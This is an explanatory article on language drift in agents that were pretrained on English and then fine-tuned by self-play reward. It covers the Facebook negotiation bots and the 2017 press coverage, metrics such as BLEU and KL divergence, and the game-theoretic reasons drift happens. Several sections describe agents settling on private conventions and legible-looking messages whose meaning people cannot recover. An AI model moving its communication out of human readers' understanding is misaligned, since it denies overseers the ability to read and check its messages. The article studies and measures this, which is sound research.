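# Language drift in English-pretrained agents fine-tuned by self-play

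## What is language drift, and where was it first seen?

Language drift happens when an AI agent's messages move away from the human language it first learned, during later training that rewards it only for success at a task. The agent first learns usable English from human writing. Its developers then pair it with a partner, usually a second neural network, and adjust one or both according to how well the pair does at a joint task, such as describing a picture so that the partner can pick it out. As the pair's scores rise, the agent's messages lose their grammar or use English words in new ways, and a person who replaces the partner often does worse than the machine did.

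Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, give two examples from earlier experiments. The question "is it a cat?" shrinks to "is cat?", which people can still follow, and "an old teaching" comes to stand for "an old man", which nobody could guess. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, write that messages may diverge from natural language "easily and radically", whereas Lu and colleagues describe a slow loss. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish damage to grammar, damage to literal meaning, and private understandings between partners.

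Developers could let two networks exchange raw numbers, which would be quicker, but *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur et al., 2017) gives two reasons for making agents use English words. First, people can read the logs, and a person can later replace either agent. Second, words limit how much an agent can send, so an agent describing an image cannot simply hand over the network's entire numerical representation of it. Drift undermines the first advantage but leaves the second in place.

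### Pretraining, then reward

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next one. After "I would like the", a model that has learned from people haggling over books, hats and balls might give "hat" 0.4, "ball" 0.3 and "book" 0.25, and spread the remainder over everything else. To write, the model draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a fresh set of probabilities and draws again. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its words. (Many models work with pieces of words, or tokens, but the principle is the same.)

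Pretraining sets these probabilities by imitation. Developers show the model human text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the words people wrote more probable. This makes the model fluent but not good at completing tasks. Lu and colleagues note that dialogue agents with only this training tend to give uninformative replies, such as recommending generic places to a user who wants to book a restaurant.

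The second stage is therefore reward fine-tuning. One agent, the sender, has information that another, the receiver, needs. In Lu and colleagues' formal version, the sender sees an observation *o* and produces a message *m*. The receiver receives *m* and takes an action *a*, and both agents get the same reward *R*(*o*, *a*). In a picture game, *o* is the target picture, *a* is the receiver's choice, and the reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The formula for the reward does not include the message, so any wording that leads to the right action earns the full reward.

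Ideally the receiver would be a person, but people are slow and expensive, and experiments with them are hard to repeat. Developers therefore usually substitute a second model and have the two interact during training, which is called self-play. In 2020, Lu and colleagues described the standard way to build a goal-directed dialogue agent as pretraining two models on human language, then fine-tuning at least one of them for task success.

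### How a task score reaches the sender's words

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the final result. This requires the result to change smoothly with the parameters, but choosing words prevents that because a message can't contain slightly more "hat" and slightly less "ball". Researchers get around this problem in two main ways.

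With a policy gradient (the usual algorithm is REINFORCE), the sender draws a message, the pair plays the game to the end, and the update raises or lowers the probability of that message according to the score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid o)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the sender's parameters, *J* for the expected reward, *p*θ(*m* | *o*) for the probability of the message given what the sender saw, and *b* for a baseline, often the average reward so far. Messages that do better than average become more probable, and the others become less probable. Suppose a sender describes two balls as "two balls" nine times in ten and as "ball ball" once in ten, and the receiver acts correctly on "ball ball". The update then makes "ball ball" more probable, since it got the same score "two balls" would have. The method needs only a numerical score from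 the game. Its estimate is right on average, but it varies so much from one sample to the next that learning is slow.

The other route is the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The sender adds a random number *g* to the logarithm of each word's probability and sends the word with the highest total, which amounts to an ordinary random draw. For the learning step, the procedure replaces that all-or-nothing choice with a smooth blend of all the words, in which word *i* has the weight

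$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The receiver reads a real word, but training uses the receiver's error to correct the sender as though it had sent the blend. The sender therefore gets an estimate of which other words would have worked better, as well as whether its message worked. A smaller temperature τ makes the blend more like a single word, which makes the estimate less biased but noisier. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still lists this trade-off among the method's properties. The method also requires the receiver's error to be smooth, as it is when the receiver assigns probabilities to the possible answers.

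The choice between the two methods affects the speed and stability of training, but neither protects the English, because the only signal is the task result. Lu and colleagues preferred the Gumbel method for its lower noise, but they expected drift with it too.

### "Deal or No Deal?"

The first well-known case came from a negotiation experiment at Facebook's AI research laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which made the whole pool worth 10 points to it, and the researchers chose the values so that the two agents could not both score 10. The agents exchanged messages until one signalled a deal, and then each separately reported the split. Both scored zero if their reports conflicted or if they walked away, which was allowed after ten turns. Although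 they were opponents, both therefore had a stake in understanding each other.

To teach the agents how people bargain, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play the game in pairs. This produced 5,808 dialogues of about seven turns each, with about eight words per turn. The pairs reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The supervised stage used only these dialogues. A small recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, learned to predict both the words and the final split. Its English was limited compared with that of later models. When copies of it negotiated with each other, 76% of their messages repeated a message from the training data word for word. It was fluent within that narrow range but negotiated poorly, compromising too readily.

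For the self-play stage, the researchers had one copy of the model, agent A, bargain with another, agent B, in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each conversation, a policy gradient adjusted A's probabilities according to the points A had won, giving more credit to words near the end. The researchers also tried updating both agents, which they report "led to divergence from human language". They describe this finding in one sentence, without a sample dialogue or a measurement of how far the messages had moved.

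It does describe two countermeasures. Agent B stayed fixed as the supervised model, so A always had to use language that a partner trained on human dialogues could understand. After every four reinforcement learning updates, A also received one supervised update, which pulled it back towards the human dialogues. The paper has no experiment that applies only one of these measures, so how much each contributed is unknown.

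Together they kept the language usable, and few of the people who later bargained with the agents seemed to realise they were dealing with machines. The language still shifted somewhat. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real human text, rose from 5.47 for the supervised model to 5.86 after self-play. A perplexity of 5.47 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five and a half equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues caution that the rise need not mean worse English, because an agent that bargains differently will also say different things.

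Freezing the partner kept the agent's English readable, but the agent still specialised in that partner. After self-play training, it scored 7.1 points to the frozen supervised model's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the 4.7 of the supervised agent, which had no self-play training, and it closed fewer deals (67.3% against 76.5%). Agents with goal-based training often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the frozen model but drove people away.

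An agent trained without reinforcement learning had the highest average score against people, 5.2. Before each reply, it generated ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. This planning method, called rollouts, does not change the model's word probabilities.

The agents that combined both methods had one habit that comes close to drift, although they used only English words. They would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that because such openings usually came at the end of the human dialogues, the models had learned that messages beginning this way rarely met with further bargaining, and so used them to get offers accepted.

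### The summer of 2017

Facebook announced the work in June 2017 in a post on its engineering site. The post repeated the paper's explanation for keeping agent B fixed. It also included a claim that is not in the paper, that when both agents were learning they had "developed their own language for negotiating". That phrase led to the headlines.

On 20 June The Atlantic printed one of the drifted negotiations, which the linguistics blog Language Log reproduced. An agent named Bob produced "i can i i everything else", and an agent named Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me", repeating the last two words several more times. In mid-July Fast Co. Design published a similar extract and quoted Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, who explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English language." The magazine called this a programming mistake, but it is more exact to say that the reward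 measured only the deal.

By the end of July, new versions of the story claimed that Facebook had shut its system down because the bots had invented a language. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017) traced part of how the claim spread. Most Indian news agencies relied on the wire service IANS, which cited a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr piece from the day before. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), a mocking rebuttal published on 1 August, reported that the Sun in Britain had asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The BBC assigned a technology reporter to debunk the claims, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017).

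Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the agents "started using words in ways that people wouldn't". He considered this neither important nor particularly surprising. "There was no panic," he said, and the project had not closed. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those runs and added techniques that kept the agents to English. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reported a post in which Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and irresponsible, and pointed out that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI. The press was right that the messages left English and that the researchers ended those runs, but the fear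 it described was invented.

The meaning of the odd messages is less certain than either side suggested. In Fast Co. Design, Batra gave the analogy of an agent saying "the" five times, which its partner may take as a request for five copies of an item. Nearly nine years later, Fortune (2026) similarly interpreted "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. That is possible, since the agents had to communicate quantities, but neither the paper nor Facebook's post reports a test of whether the number of repetitions tracked the number of items. Repetition can also arise without any such meaning. Lee and colleagues, working on translation, found that a sender with no incentive to end its sentence tended to transmit the same token repeatedly.

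### Codes that start from nothing

The phrase "invented their own language" better describes another line of research, in which agents begin with no language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two such agents meaningless symbols and a game about 64 objects of different colours, shapes and styles. One agent had to find out two properties of an object that only the other could see. The agents earned near-perfect rewards with codes that people could not interpret. When there were as many symbols as objects, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, and the agents' success rate on objects outside the training set fell to 25.6%.

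Language drift happens in agents that already know English, so researchers can compare their messages with what the same agents wrote before they were trained on the reward, and with what people write. Codes invented from scratch don't allow that comparison. They are also easy to recognize as codes, while a drifted message may still look like a sentence. Das and colleagues had run both kinds of experiment a few months before the Facebook paper: a symbol game in which agents started from scratch, and an image-guessing game in which agents were pretrained on human dialogue to keep them from inventing an uninterpretable language. The negotiation experiment showed that pretraining in English does not by itself keep agents using it once both are learning from the reward.

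## In what ways can a message drift, and how is each measured?

In its early runs, the Facebook team did not measure how far its agents' messages drifted from human language. Measuring this requires deciding what counts as drift. "Is cat?" is ungrammatical but still makes sense, while a grammatical sentence can mislead everyone except the partner that has learned to interpret it. Lazaridou and colleagues separate three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. Semantic drift occurs when the literal meaning of the words no longer fits the thing they describe. Pragmatic drift occurs when the message is fluent and true, but the receiver infers something from it that a person would not. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review of the field, repeats this division.

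### The picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues' examples come from a game with two pictures. Both agents see the pictures, but only the sender knows which one is the target. It writes a message, and the receiver (their "listener") has to pick the target rather than the other picture, the distractor. The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 computer-made images with about six human captions each, many about two characters called Mike and Jenny. The researchers built 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the two pictures look more alike. All figures below are for difficult pairs, where guessing succeeds half the time.

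In a small trial with people, with 50 rounds per condition, the receiver found the right picture 81% of the time when the sender passed on a random human caption of the target. Accuracy rose to 97% when the sender could see the distractor and choose the caption accordingly. Good English is therefore not always enough to win. The sending agent also has to pick the detail that separates the two pictures, and training with the reward is supposed to teach it to do this.

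Most of the senders started from a captioning model, which had learned from human captions to describe one picture at a time. The team tested the trained senders with three kinds of listener. The joint listener learns alongside the sender, as in ordinary self-play. The fixed listener was trained beforehand on human captions, chosen for sharing few words with the distractor's captions, and did not change afterwards. Human listeners gave 400 judgements per sender, in sessions that mixed messages from several senders so that nobody could get used to one sender's habits.

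Three of the senders show how the measures behave:

| Sender | log p(m) | log p(m given picture) | Single-word overlap | Three-word overlap | Success with joint listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning, nothing to hold the English | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
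| Reward and captioning practice together | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

### Grammar and fluency

The second sender in the table produced "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated to the end. To put a number on such structural drift, Lazaridou and colleagues give the message *m* to a separate pretrained language model, which never sees the pictures, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each word *w*:

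$$\log p(m) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The total log probability is never above zero, and the lower it is, the less the message resembles the text the model learned from. With natural logarithms, −8.63 is a probability of about 1 in 5,600, which is high for one particular sentence. Every extra word lowers the total, so a long message scores worse than a short one of the same quality, but −442 is too low for length to explain. A five-word caption that scores −8.63 loses about 1.7 per word, and at that rate a 25-word caption, the longest in the dataset, would score about −43.

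Averaging the negative log-likelihood over words removes the effect of message length. Lu and colleagues report this measure for a translation game that Lee and colleagues devised. The sender translates French into English, the receiver translates that English into German, and only the German counts towards the reward. Training on the reward alone raised the negative log-likelihood of the English from 2.49 to 5.33. Read as per-word averages, these values mean that predicting each English word was on average as hard for the language model as choosing among about 12 equally likely words before this training and about 206 after it.

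*GlossoGen* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models that exchange messages in groups, scoring their messages with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It averages the surprise (the negative log-probability) per token within each message, then across the messages of a round, then across rounds, and converts the result into a perplexity. High values point to codes and shorthand. The score excludes single-token messages, because GPT-2 has no earlier words from which to predict them, so it would miss agents that shortened their code to one token per message.

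A language model's fluency score also depends on its training text. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on image captions, so it would give ordinary English on other subjects a low score. For a related reason, Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with language models trained on four different bodies of text. But no choice of training text lets the score show whether a message has kept its meaning. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, a sender meant to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" writes "democracy is a political system", which would pass any test of fluency.

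### Literal meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues illustrate semantic drift with the message "the tent is in the tree", in which they take "tree" to refer to the ground. This example is weaker than it looks because the sender could only choose among sentences from a captioning model that training left unchanged. The reward may have made it pick such sentences more often, but cannot have created the error. Lee and colleagues have a clearer case, in which one sender began to write "punk" for "child". In 35 test sentences where the human English had "child", it wrote "punk" 15 times, though nothing in its training data connected the two words. The receiver had learned the new meaning too, and used the right German word for a child in its translations.

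Counting works only after somebody has noticed the odd word. Lazaridou and colleagues automate the check by showing the target picture to a captioning model and computing log p(m | i), the log probability of the message given the picture. A false description should score low, but so does a garbled one, because nonsense is improbable whatever the picture shows. That is why the "camping" sender, whose main problem was grammar, fell to −279.55 on a measure meant to test meaning. The "tent is in the tree" sender averaged −8.79, close to the captioning model's −7.72, partly because its sentences came from a captioning model.

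The team also tested whether each score differed between messages that people understood and those they misread. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine senders tested when measured by simple word overlap, and for none when measured by the log-probability given the picture.

Overlap compares the message with the human captions of the target, either in single words, leaving out very common ones, or in runs of three words. It treats the captions as mentioning everything true about the picture, so a sender loses points for a correct remark that no captioner made. Single-word overlap also ignores order. The sender that combined reward with captioning practice wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", yet its single-word overlap averaged 0.78, above the captioning model's 0.73. Its three-word overlap, which depends on order, was lower than the captioning model's, at 0.18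 against 0.30.

None of these scores depends on the distractor. As a result, they are easy to apply to other tasks, but they measure only whether a message describes the target, not whether it distinguishes the target from the distractor.

Lu and colleagues test meaning by retrieval. A network that matches sentences with pictures uses the English message to rank the correct picture against 19 others. The score is the percentage of trials in which the correct picture ranks first, and chance is 5%. The pretrained sender scored 21.9% and the drifted one 9.7%. The drop is clear, but the range is narrow because the pretrained sender's translations were already poor and a message can retrieve the right picture with a few correct nouns and no grammar.

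With an artificial language, the measurement can be exact. Lu and colleagues also used a game named after the philosopher David Lewis, in which an object has five properties with five possible values each, and every value has its own word. The correct message 𝓛(*o*) for an object *o* is then a list of five words, and the language score is the share of positions in which the sender's message *s*(*o*) has the right one:

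$$LS = \frac{1}{5\,|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \sum_{l=1}^{5} \left[\mathcal{L}(o)_l = s(o)_l\right]$$

Here 𝓞 is a set of objects kept out of training, and the bracket is 1 when the words match and 0 when they don't. The task score counts, in the same way, how many properties the receiver reconstructs. A task score above the language score means that the receiver is getting some objects right from wrong words, as happened after training on the reward alone. The researchers could also follow a single swap. The sender at first mostly used word 22 for value 22, which is correct, but over the course of training word 21 replaced it. In real English, many different sentences can be right, so there is no single correct message to compare against.

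### BLEU

Translation researchers had long dealt with that problem by comparing a machine's output with a human translation, and the usual tool for the comparison, BLEU, became the main language score in the translation game. It counts how many of the output's single words also occur in the human reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A word that the reference contains once can count only once, however often the output repeats it. BLEU combines the four shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ in a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference:

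$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

BLEU scores lie between 0 and 1, though papers usually multiply them by 100. In the translation game, the BLEU of the German is the task score and the BLEU of the English is the language score. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training on the reward alone raised the German BLEU from 15.68 to 27.11 and lowered the English BLEU from 29.39 to 14.5.

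One of Lee and colleagues' drifted messages shows how BLEU is calculated. The human translation was "a child sitting on a rock formation", and the sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Four of the sender's eight words count as matches ("a" twice, "sitting" once, "on" once), as do two of its seven word pairs, but none of its three-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the match rates for the different lengths, so the score is zero, which is why researchers compute it over a complete test set. *Correction of Noisy Sentences using a Monolingual Corpus* (2011) notes BLEU's poor performance on individual sentences. Had the sender written "kid" instead of "punk", the score would have been the same because neither word is in the reference, so BLEU gives no credit for a synonym and no extra penalty for a word that has changed its meaning.

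BLEU also gives every word in the reference equal weight, so losing "a" lowers the score as much as losing "child". *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) lists this among several limitations. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) cites earlier findings that a huge number of different translations can receive the same score and that BLEU agrees less with human judges when translations are bad. Both problems matter here because a drifting sender moves towards the kind of text on which BLEU is least reliable.

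Repetition at the end of a message distorts BLEU further, because the extra words match nothing in the reference and lower the share of matches at every n-gram length. Lee and colleagues therefore stopped the English from growing longer than the French. When Lu and colleagues ran their reward-only training with a similar limit, English BLEU ended at 23.41 instead of 14.5 and retrieval at 18.9% instead of 9.7%, but the fluency figure barely moved, from 5.33 to 5.04. The shorter messages had drifted moderately as measured by BLEU, but they were nearly as unlikely under the language model as before.

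To see whether the scores agreed with human opinion, Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. The judges preferred the pretrained sender's translation to the drifted sender's in 75% of comparisons when they could also see the French, and in 84% when they saw only the English. This supports the measures where drift is severe, but most differences between slightly drifted senders were too small to detect reliably with the number of judgements collected.

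### Distance from human language as a whole

The scores so far evaluate what the sender writes, so a sender could do well on all of them with a few safe sentences, even if it had lost the ability to produce most of what people say. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds RealNLL, which measures how improbable a human translation of a French sentence is under the trained sender. RealNLL can disagree with the other scores. One of the paper's methods against drift kept BLEU high and produced English that a language model scored as likely, but its sender gave human translations a much lower probability than a rival method's sender did. Like RealNLL, the perplexity that the Facebook team reported for its negotiators is computed on human-written text.

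Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, build their definition of drift in the same direction. Their subject is large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and that developers then reward for correct answers. For a prompt *x*, they compare the distribution of what people would write, *P*, with the model's distribution π:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

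The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*ₖₗ is the average, over texts that people would write, of the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit if the model almost never produces something that people often write. Nobody can calculate it in full because the human distribution *P* has no known formula. But only the model's term changes during training, and RealNLL estimates that term from a sample of human text. The divergence covers the model's answers as well as its wording, so a model that solves problems people usually get wrong moves away from *P* even if its prose is plain.

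In their experiments, Sullivan and Koller use legibility to other models as a substitute for legibility to people. They cut off a model's written reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and ask three other small language models to guess the first model's answer. The three models do not see the original question, so they cannot simply solve it, and they are scored on whether they match the first model's answer, even if it is wrong. Sullivan and Koller concede that these three models have themselves drifted from human language to an unknown degree, but argue that they are unlikely to have all drifted in the same way. Reasoning in faultless English can still score badly if it never restates the question. The test also uses no human readers, and people may not be able to follow text that other models can.

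### True sentences with private meanings

Scores computed from the text alone, or from the text and the target, cannot detect pragmatic drift. In one of Lazaridou and colleagues' test rounds, the sender wrote "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant, but the joint listener picked the right one.

A true sentence can carry a private meaning because the sender has several true sentences to choose from, and its choice can convey information. Suppose the sender happens to mention the hat a little more often when the target is the darker picture. Training corrects the listener after each round, so it gradually learns to choose the darker picture when it reads "Mike has a hat". The pair then wins more of those rounds, and the reward strengthens the sender's habit. The sentence doesn't have to be false, or even unusual. Lazaridou and colleagues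 suggest brightness as one possible private meaning and "Mike has a yellow hat" as another, but they did not establish which cue the listener was using. They compare such conventions to the "conceptual pacts" that people form in conversation, when two speakers settle on their own name for a thing.

One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without any other kind of drift. The sender could not write its own messages. It could only choose among the captions, up to five, that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and literally true. The training runs differed in how much of the system learned from the reward. When only the part that ranks the captions learned, the agents succeeded in 88% of rounds, and human listeners reading the same sender's messages succeeded in 92%. When the sender's image-processing network learned as well, the agents reached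 92% and people 90%. When the listener's image network also learned, the agents reached 96% and people fell to 88%.

As the reward could alter more of the system, the agents did better together and people did worse with them. The four-point fall among people is modest, and if each figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, it is just under two standard errors, so chance is a possible though not very likely explanation. The agents' eight-point rise over the same steps makes the pattern more convincing. The image networks probably matter because they determine which features of a picture the agents can use, and once both can change, the pair can converge on features that no person would look for. In their other experiments, the researchers kept the joint listener's image network frozen to prevent additional drift.

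The measure of pragmatic drift is the gap between success with the joint listener and success with people. The gap alone does not identify pragmatic drift, because bad grammar and wrong words also widen it. The "camping" sender had a gap of 20 points. The largest gap was for agents that started without English and built a code from 100 arbitrary symbols, with up to ten in a message. They succeeded 98% of the time with their partner and 50% with people, which is chance. Their code would fail any test of English. The caption-choosing sender had a gap of only eight points, but testing its English would not have revealed any problem.

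A gap of zero between the joint listener's accuracy and people's does not prove that the sender hasn't drifted, since the joint listener may be poor at reading plain English. A simple program that always sent the most distinctive human caption got 73% with its joint listener and 87% with people. A sender could lose much of that 14-point advantage to private conventions before the gap turned positive. The change from −4 to +8 points in the caption experiment is therefore more informative than the final figure.

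Lu and colleagues otherwise follow the same taxonomy, but their third category is "functional drift" rather than pragmatic drift. In functional drift, the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out another trade. The sender's words don't match its own actions, whereas in pragmatic drift the two agents act consistently with each other but a person doesn't share their understanding. The Facebook negotiators' habit of saying "Deal" before a counter-offer is closer to functional drift.

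### Standing in for people

Some researchers look for a simulated listener that fails where people would fail. Lazaridou and colleagues found that success with their fixed listener significantly predicted success with people. The "camping" sender succeeded 63% of the time with the fixed listener and 62% with people. For a sender that a KL penalty kept closer to its pretrained English, the fixed listener overestimated success with people, at 77% against 69%.

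*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) tested senders with listeners that had learned the same task but had not trained with the sender. The listener had to pick one of three pictures of coloured shapes, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time. A sender free to use GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens succeeded in 94% of new games with the listener it had trained with, but in only 36% with an unfamiliar one. Only 1% of its tokens came from the vocabulary of the shape descriptions. A sender limited to the 15 tokens of that vocabulary had 100% overlap with it by design, but its success still dropped from 90% to 80% with an unfamiliar listener. Wang and colleagues call the problem semantic drift, but their test detects private conventions of any kind. It can miss faults that all the listeners share, because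 they learned from similar data.

Newer systems are still tested by how often people succeed with their messages. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes training vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, with a simulated listener that predicts where a person would look while reading. People's success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. A score based on similarity to the model's earlier, wordier English might have counted the shorter descriptions as drift.

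## Why does a task reward change what words mean?

Drift scores compare messages with English, but the task reward depends only on how well the agents do the task. A pair of agents that says "red" for blue and "blue" for red therefore gets the same reward as a pair that speaks English, as long as both agents make the swap.

### Many codes with the same score

The expected reward of a pair is an average over situations *o*, messages *m* and actions *a*:

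$$J = \sum_{o,\,m,\,a} p(o)\; S(m \mid o)\; L(a \mid m)\; R(o,a)$$

Here *p*(*o*) is how often a situation comes up, *S* is the probability that the sender writes *m* in that situation, and *L* is the probability that the receiver answers *m* with action *a*. If the same permutation of the messages, whichever it is, applies to both agents, the sender writes *m′* where it used to write *m*, and the receiver treats *m′* as it used to treat *m*. The sum then contains the same products in a different order, so *J* stays the same.

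*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that two situations and two messages allow exactly two perfect codes. At most one of them can be English. The artificial language that Lu and colleagues used for their drift experiments has 25 words for 25 property values, which can be paired one-to-one in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways, all with the same reward. The same argument applies to whole sentences, so some of the equally good codes swap the meanings of sentences in ways that no word-by-word dictionary could capture.

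*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes relabellings of this kind for cooperative games in general. In its simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play scored the full point, but they failed with agents from separate training runs, because nothing made different runs settle on the same lever. Similarly, two agents that have swapped the meanings of two words can coordinate with each other but fail with a person who joins later.

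A code and its relabelled version earn exactly the same reward only if nothing else in the game depends on the wording. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines a symmetry as a relabelling that changes neither the reward nor the way the game unfolds. A penalty for each word would break the symmetry, since longer codes would then earn less than shorter ones. Pretraining doesn't change the symmetry of the reward, but it gives English a head start because English is the only code both agents know when self-play begins.

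In *Language, Meaning and Games*, the economists Demichelis and Weibull (2008) give players a preference for honesty that ranks below their payoff, so it decides only between options with equal payoffs. This preference is enough to rank English above its relabelled copies, but a task reward alone doesn't include it.

### A game with two buttons

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) work out how two learners end up with one code or the other. The sender (their "instructor") sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The receiver (their "executor") then pushes a button. Pushing red for a triangle or blue for a square earns a reward of 1.

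A single number describes each agent. Let *s* be the probability that the sender names the right button, and *r* the probability that the receiver pushes the button the message names. A pair with *s* = *r* = 1 speaks perfect English. A pair with *s* = *r* = 0 also wins every time, since the sender always names the wrong button and the receiver always pushes the other one. In general the pair succeeds when both agents follow English or both go against it:

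$$J = sr + (1-s)(1-r)$$

Training changes each number in the direction that raises *J*, at a rate given by the slopes:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2r - 1 \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r} = 2s - 1$$

Jacob and colleagues put an extra ½ in front of *J*, which makes the slopes *r* − ½ and *s* − ½. The ½ doesn't belong there when each right button earns one point, but it only halves the speed, and the pair follows the same path to the same end. The times below use their version.

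The sender's slope depends only on the receiver. If the receiver follows English more than half the time, naming the right button pays and *s* rises; otherwise *s* falls. The receiver's slope depends on the sender in the same way. Each agent therefore moves towards whatever habit its partner has at the moment, while the partner moves too. When the learning steps are very small, adding and subtracting the two equations shows what happens over time *t*, starting from *s*₀ and *r*₀:

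$$s + r - 1 = (s_0 + r_0 - 1)\,e^{t} \qquad s - r = (s_0 - r_0)\,e^{-t}$$

The two agents grow more alike, and the sum of their numbers moves further from 1, so the outcome depends on which side of 1 the sum starts. This is Jacob and colleagues' Proposition 1. If *s*₀ + *r*₀ is less than 1, the pair drifts until "push red" means blue, and if it is more than 1, the pair converges on English. If it is exactly 1, both numbers approach ½, where the messages carry no information, but any small disturbance sends the pair toward one of the other two outcomes.

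Take a receiver that starts at 0.6, so that it understands English somewhat, and a sender that starts at 0.3. The sum is 0.9.

| Time | Sender *s* | Receiver *r* | Share of rounds the pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the sender's English improves, because the receiver follows English more often than not. But the receiver's slope is −0.2 and the sender's is 0.1, so the receiver initially unlearns English twice as fast as the sender learns it. The receiver's probability of following English falls to ½ at *t* = ½ ln 3, about 0.55, and after that the sender's English gets worse too. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of updates, so with steps of 0.01 this happens after about 55 updates. The pair's score rises throughout, but the success rate for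 a person who says "push red" and wants red falls from 60% before training to 0% after it.

Even a better receiver, one that starts at 0.8, ends up with the swapped code if the sender starts below 0.2. Jacob and colleagues also prove that sharing the receiver between two senders with different tasks prevents the swap in this game if the receiver starts above ½.

A small preference for literal use would not bring the pair in the table to English either. Suppose each agent earns a bonus *b* whenever it uses or follows a message literally, and a right button is still worth 1. English is now the single best code, but the slopes become 2*r* − 1 + *b* and 2*s* − 1 + *b*, and the border moves only from 1 to 1 − *b*. A pair that starts with *r* + *s* = 0.9 needs a bonus of more than 0.1 to reach English. Once a pair has settled on the swapped code, it stays there for any bonus below 1, because neither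 agent gains by changing on its own.

The relative speed of the two learners also moves the border. If the sender learns *k* times as fast as the receiver, the pair reaches English when √*k* (*r*₀ − ½) is greater than ½ − *s*₀. In the example, the sender must learn more than four times as fast as the receiver. If the receiver doesn't learn at all, the sender reaches English whenever the receiver starts above ½. This is one reason to freeze the partner, as the Facebook team did with its negotiators. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that relative learning speed also significantly changes the codes of agents that start with no language.

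### Why a pair leaves English

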